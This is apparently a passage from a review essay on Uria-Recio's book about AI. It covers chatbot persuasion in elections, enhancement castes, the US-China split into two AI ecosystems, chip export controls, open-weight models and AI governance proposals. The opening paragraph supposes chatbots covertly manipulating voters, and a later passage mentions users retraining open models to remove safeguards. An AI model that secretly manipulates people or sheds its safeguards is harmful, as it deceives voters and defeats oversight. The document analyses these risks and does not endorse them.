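Unlike Cambridge Analytica's advertisements, a chatbot can answer a voter's own objections for as long as the voter keeps talking. That may make it more persuasive, whether it argues openly or hides its purpose. Open argument threatens democracy less than secret manipulation does, because people know it is happening and the other side can do the same. That protection depends on both sides having good models. A government or company that controlled the only widely used chatbots could have them argue openly for one side and refuse to argue for the other. Secret persuasion that reached most voters could matter in a very close election even if its effect were small.

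Uria-Recio has a related worry about truth, which the evidence supports. Epoch AI found that American adults could identify images from early versions of the image generator Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, which is close to guessing. He prefers critical thinking to regulating misinformation, which he fears would lead to censorship. Looking harder at a picture will not help much if people cannot see the difference, but they can still check who published it.

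A writer for Tech Policy Press argues that attention to manipulation distracts from economic inequality, and that democracy depends on limiting that inequality through redistribution. If so, Uria-Recio's argument about wealth is a better reason to fear for democracy than his argument about Cambridge Analytica, and the redistribution he distrusts in chapter 23 is part of the remedy.

### Castes and eugenics

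Uria-Recio's forecast starts from the claim that expensive enhancements will go to the rich first. He expects the castes to be political as well as biological. A technologically advanced ruling class would control AI, and politics would eventually centre on what he calls "species identities".

The claim about cost has good support. Casgevy, a gene-editing treatment for sickle cell disease that American regulators approved in 2023, had a list price of $2.2 million. But insurers and public health systems pay for treatments like this, so a high price does not always restrict them to the rich. Insurers would have little reason, however, to cover an enhancement for healthy people.

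There is much less evidence that money can buy a biological advantage. Neuralink's implants let paralysed people control a computer, which healthy people can already do. Some American companies sell genetic screening of embryos to parents using IVF, including predictions of height or intelligence. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani and colleagues (2019) estimated that choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Expensive schools probably do more for a rich family's children, but better predictions or more embryos could increase the gain from screening.

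Children also would not inherit most of the technologies in Uria-Recio's forecast, such as brain implants and bionic arms. Casgevy changes blood-forming cells, not eggs or sperm, so its effects are not inherited either. A family could keep such advantages only by paying for them again in each generation, which is how families already pass on privilege. A hereditary caste would need edited embryos. The scientist He Jiankui announced the first babies from edited embryos in 2018, and a Chinese court sent him to prison. Separate species are even more remote, since the castes would have to stop having children together for a very long time.

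Uria-Recio also warns of state-run eugenics programmes. According to Shortform, he argues that the technology is so expensive that generally only authoritarian governments working with private companies can afford it, and he cites robotics in Japan and DNA analysis in China. Neither example fits. Japan is a democracy, and robots do not change anyone's genes. Chinese police have collected DNA on a very large scale, but they use it for surveillance, to identify people.

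The historical cases he mentions, Nazi Germany and the United States, also suggest that eugenics doesn't need a large budget. American states sterilized more than 60,000 people in the twentieth century with ordinary surgery and court orders, and they did it in a democracy. Those programmes did need a government willing to decide who should have children. Embryo screening doesn't, because the parents choose and pay. If biological castes ever form, they seem more likely to begin with rich families paying for screening privately than with a state programme.

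## The United States, China and the book's policy proposals

Uria-Recio expects AI to divide countries as well as people. Chapter 24, "China and the Cold War of Artificial Intelligence", covers China's rise as an AI power, its government's limits on generative AI, and the American response. He concludes that the world will split into two AI ecosystems, one led by the United States and one by China. An AI ecosystem is the set of chips, models, companies, standards and rules that develop together around a leading country. He expects the two to differ in technology, ethics and governance.

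The case for this forecast is that each country's precautions give the other a reason to separate. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so China builds its own. China keeps foreign chatbots away from its public, so Chinese companies supply the home market. Other countries then have to choose a supplier, and the supplier's rules may come with the product. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government similarly predicted that whoever has the largest ecosystem "will set global AI standards". Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote this line in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, where they argue against the idea of a race.

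### Chinese plans and controls

In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The government sets the direction, but private companies build the best Chinese models. DeepSeek, whose R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Chinese government has made no concerted move to centralize computing power, a step that a state project to build general intelligence would need.

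Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and many must pass a security assessment. Research and tools that a company uses only internally are exempt. These rules support Uria-Recio's forecast that the two countries' AI ecosystems will have different ethics. Third Way's *Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race* draws a similar contrast between China's fear of unrest caused by information that is too real and America's fear of unrest caused by information that is too fake.

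The podcast summary of chapter 24 also mistakenly lists "the controversial Social Credit System" among China's efforts to control AI development. The system regulates companies and people, not AI. It is a loose collection of government databases and blacklists, much of it aimed at companies that break regulations. Courts run the best-known blacklist, for people who defy an order to pay a debt, and can stop them from buying plane and high-speed rail tickets. China has no single AI-generated score for every citizen, although many Western accounts describe one. A few cities, such as Rongcheng, have tried giving residents points. ECFR's *The China dream goes digital* describes Chinese academics' interest in streamlining the system and unifying its benchmarks, which suggests that it was fragmented.

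China does watch its citizens closely by other means. The National Endowment for Democracy's *Data-Centric Authoritarianism* describes how the Communist Party collects data on a vast scale, uses AI to interpret it, and exports its methods. This surveillance is better evidence for Uria-Recio's fear of AI-assisted repression than social credit is.

### Different goals

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official now at Stanford, argues in Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* (January 2026) that neither the United States nor China can achieve true dominance in technology, and that the two are "not converging on the same path" to leadership in AI. Kyle Chan, a China specialist, writes in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) that American laboratories concentrate on reaching artificial general intelligence, while the Chinese government wants AI in factories, hospitals,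 schools and public services. He calls China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". China's main national AI plan, the AI+ Initiative, never mentions general intelligence or superintelligence, as Transformer points out, although some Chinese founders say they are pursuing it.

These arguments count against a race with a single finish line, but Uria-Recio's forecast doesn't depend on one. Two countries that want different things from AI will probably build different products and write different rules, which makes two ecosystems more likely. Kahl accepts that the countries are competing over ecosystems. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Kahl and Mitre, lists at least five races between the two countries, including one to shape the global AI ecosystem.

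In *The US-China AI Race Has One Winner*, written for the Spanish university IE, Adriana Hoyos raises a more serious problem for the forecast. Hoyos argues that companies choose each part of their AI for what it can do and pay little attention to political camps. They use American models for difficult reasoning, and Chinese models and hardware for robots and cheap, high-volume work. Chinese manufacturers shipped more than 90% of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. If one company can use both ecosystems, the world can have both without choosing between them. However, companies can combine the two only while both governments let them, and two of Hoyos's main examples, Tesla's Chinese batteries and Apple's Chinese factories, come from manufacturing, which governments restrict far less than AI chips.

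### Chips, models and rules in late 2026

The split is clearest in chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China since October 2022. Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best processors could still rent time on them abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to stop this with a new rule. It restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an American arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

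Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) calculate in *No Red Flags* that, despite the restrictions, Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China, enough to fill one and a half very large data centres.

Chan thinks export controls are slowing Chinese laboratories now but are also pushing China to reproduce almost the entire semiconductor supply chain at home, which he believes no country has ever done. He doubts that a single Huawei chip will ever match one of Nvidia's. Chinese engineers compensate by connecting more chips and designing models that need less computing. If he is right, the controls are helping create the separate ecosystem that Uria-Recio forecasts.

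Some American officials would rather avoid that. David Sacks, while he was President Trump's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to make its own. The November rule came while the administration was divided, and in the week Trump planned to visit China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026).

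In an interview with The European Conservative in February 2025, Uria-Recio said DeepSeek's low costs had alarmed the American industry. He repeated the claim that R1 cost $6 million to train, compared with up to $150 million for OpenAI's o1. The $6 million figure is misleading because it covers only the final training run of the model on which DeepSeek built R1. It leaves out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips.

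Chinese models are now close behind American ones. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported Mozilla's estimate of a four-month gap. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and notes that it narrowed while Washington was tightening its controls. This doesn't prove that the controls were useless, because Chinese companies partly evaded them and might have caught up sooner without them.

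Arbel and Tokson reject the race as a guide to policy, but these estimates still matter because a country that was years behind could not support an ecosystem of its own. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) provides the most recent measurement, based on when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score. (Anybody can download and run open-weight models.) On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have stronger unreleased models, so the real gap could be wider.

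Models also cross the border far more easily than chips. David Edelman, a former White House official who appeared with Chan, says American companies have told him privately that they are uneasy about running Chinese open models but do so because the models cost 5% as much. Chan says many Chinese developers love using Claude, though Anthropic is tightening access.

Open weights also weaken the link between a model's origin and its ethics, because a country that adopts a Chinese model can retrain it to remove some of China's rules. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors.

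Governments take more than two approaches to those rules. The European Union has its AI Act, while the United States prefers light regulation and has rejected proposals for an international framework. China endorsed a UN resolution in 2025 calling for international regulation, according to Modern Diplomacy's *AI Sovereignty and the New Cold War*. Uria-Recio also treats Europe as a third case. Edelman heard European officials worry about the security of Chinese technology and about depending on American AI companies, which Washington could order to cut them off. Governments with both worries have a reason not to commit to either side.

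### The epilogue's proposals

Uria-Recio ends the book with a framework for managing the change. The table combines the podcast summary of the epilogue with Shortform's account of his views.

| Proposal | What he recommends | What he leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical guidelines | Developers should build human-centred principles into AI from the start | Which principles, and who chooses them |
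| Cooperation among many parties | Scientists, philosophers, politicians, business leaders and the public should set limits together | Where they would meet and how they would settle disagreements |
| Regulation | Strict rules that adapt to new technology and leave room for innovation | Which systems to ban, and who enforces the ban |
| International agreements | Governments should cooperate on AI | Which governments, on what, and how to check compliance |
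| Retraining | Workers should learn judgement, creativity and problem-solving | Who pays, and for which jobs |
| Safety nets | Governments should protect people who lose their work | How large the payments are and who funds them |

These proposals are mostly aims, and few governments or companies would object to them. Uria-Recio asks about several of the missing details, such as how to decide which AI systems to prohibit and who should set the criteria. The questions are useful, but a lawmaker could not draft a bill from the answers.

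His position on regulation is especially unclear. He wants rules that are stringent but not overly so. In an interview with The European Conservative, he called the EU's AI Act restrictive, said it had contributed to the EU falling behind, and contrasted Vice President JD Vance's clarity with the European Commission president's "bureaucratic speech". The Act was the most detailed attempt yet to write the kind of law he recommends, but he does not say which parts he would keep. He is more specific about basic income. He fears that the few large corporations whose taxes would fund it would decide who receives money and on what conditions.

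### Davos and misinformation

Uria-Recio adds three priorities of his own: individual freedom, transparency and open-source development. He also worries that bodies such as the World Economic Forum might use AI to shape society against the interests of individuals and sovereign nations. The Forum, a Swiss non-profit that brings politicians and executives together at Davos, has influence but cannot pass laws.

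His distrust conflicts with his second proposal. The Forum has spent decades promoting "multi-stakeholder" cooperation, the same term the podcast uses for what he recommends. He could answer that the Forum invites the powerful and leaves out the public, whom he wants to include. He would then need a way to choose the public's representatives, or business leaders will dominate his version too.

In January 2024 the World Economic Forum ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. Uria-Recio fears that regulating it would lead to censorship. His own chapter on China supports this fear, because a government that decides what chatbots may say can use that power to protect itself. If a democracy gave an official this power, every later government would have it too.

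Uria-Recio's alternative, critical thinking, works better when people can tell where an image came from. Some rules can help with that without making the state a judge of truth. For example, a law can require companies to label AI-generated images and leave people free to publish them. China has required such labels since September 2025, and the EU's AI Act contains a similar duty. Labels fit Uria-Recio's call for transparency, but people who set out to deceive will remove them.

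### The case for open source

Uria-Recio told TheAIML that open source was probably the best path for AI. A year later he called open-source projects "crucial for the safe development of AI" and feared that Trump's coming AI plan would harm them by restricting collaboration between Chinese and American scientists. The plan, published that July, encouraged open models.

His argument is mainly about power. A company that controls a closed model can raise its price, change its political slant or refuse service. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe, which people can cook at home whatever happens to the restaurant. Outsiders can also examine an open model for faults. But most "open" models are only open-weight, meaning that their trained parameters are released. Strictly open-source models also come with the code and other materials needed to study and rebuild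 them. Open weights alone therefore provide more of the freedom Uria-Recio wants than of the transparency he wants.

Open source does not resolve Uria-Recio's doubt about whether a superintelligence would share human values. It changes who can control a system, which helps little if nobody can control it, and it would let more people attempt dangerous modifications.

The main objection to open release is that a company cannot recall a model once its weights are public. If criminals use a closed model to write malware, the company can block them or change the model. Copies of an open model spread to computers the company cannot reach, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. Supporters of openness reply that a model adds danger only if it can do harm that existing models cannot, and that people defending against attacks get the same tools. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that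 developers decide how openly to release each model according to its risk.

The reply is convincing for a model that trails others already on the market, but much weaker for the first model with a dangerous new ability. Even Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta and for years the best-known corporate advocate of open models, wrote in 2025 that his company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025). In 2026 he again argued for spreading superintelligence widely to keep a balance of power, according to ICT Business. On the same day, Meta released the weights of a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark 1.2.

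The best open-weight models now come from China, whose AI policy Uria-Recio warns about. American caution about releasing weights therefore achieves little by itself. If Chinese companies keep publishing theirs, anyone can download a similarly capable model about three months after American companies start selling one. People who want independence from a few American companies rely on Chinese ones, which Beijing could order to stop publishing. But Beijing could not withdraw the models already released, so the permanence that worries critics of open release protects users in this case.

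### What became of the other approaches

In early 2024, Uria-Recio discussed three other ways to control AI. One was Anthropic's constitution, a set of written principles used to train its model Claude. Anthropic kept the method and in January 2026 published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind the principles. Training a model on principles does not guarantee that it will follow them.

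He also cited OpenAI's promise to spend 20% of its budget on controlling superintelligence. The promise, made in July 2023, was for 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both its leaders resigned. One of them said the team had struggled to get enough computing power.

The third approach was containment, which Mustafa Suleyman set out in *The Coming Wave* (2023). Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind and now runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed limiting the spread of dangerous technology through audits, treaties and control of scarce supplies such as advanced chips. Of these measures, governments have pursued chip controls most vigorously, though mainly to hold back a rival country.

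### Agreements between rivals

Uria-Recio calls for international cooperation, which is harder to achieve in a world divided into two ecosystems. On 9 November 2026 six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but neither the United States nor China did. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

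In June, the historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) describes one race between companies and another between the two superpowers, with no meaningful regulation of either. Talk of a race can make agreement harder. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a 2025 conference in Shanghai said the American plan's opening line about "global dominance" had undercut people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

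Rivals can agree on dangers that threaten them both. Edelman points out that Washington and Moscow spent decades discussing how to avoid a nuclear war that neither wanted. He sees a similar need for talks about military AI, since a faulty system could shoot down a plane and leave leaders little time to prevent a war. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, without having to settle their governments' differences over censorship or privacy.

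A limit on dangerous AI would be harder to verify than one on missiles, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell what a data centre is training. Inspectors would need access to companies and computers in the United States and China, which would restrict the national sovereignty that Uria-Recio wants to protect from the World Economic Forum. He does not say in his proposals whether he would accept that restriction.
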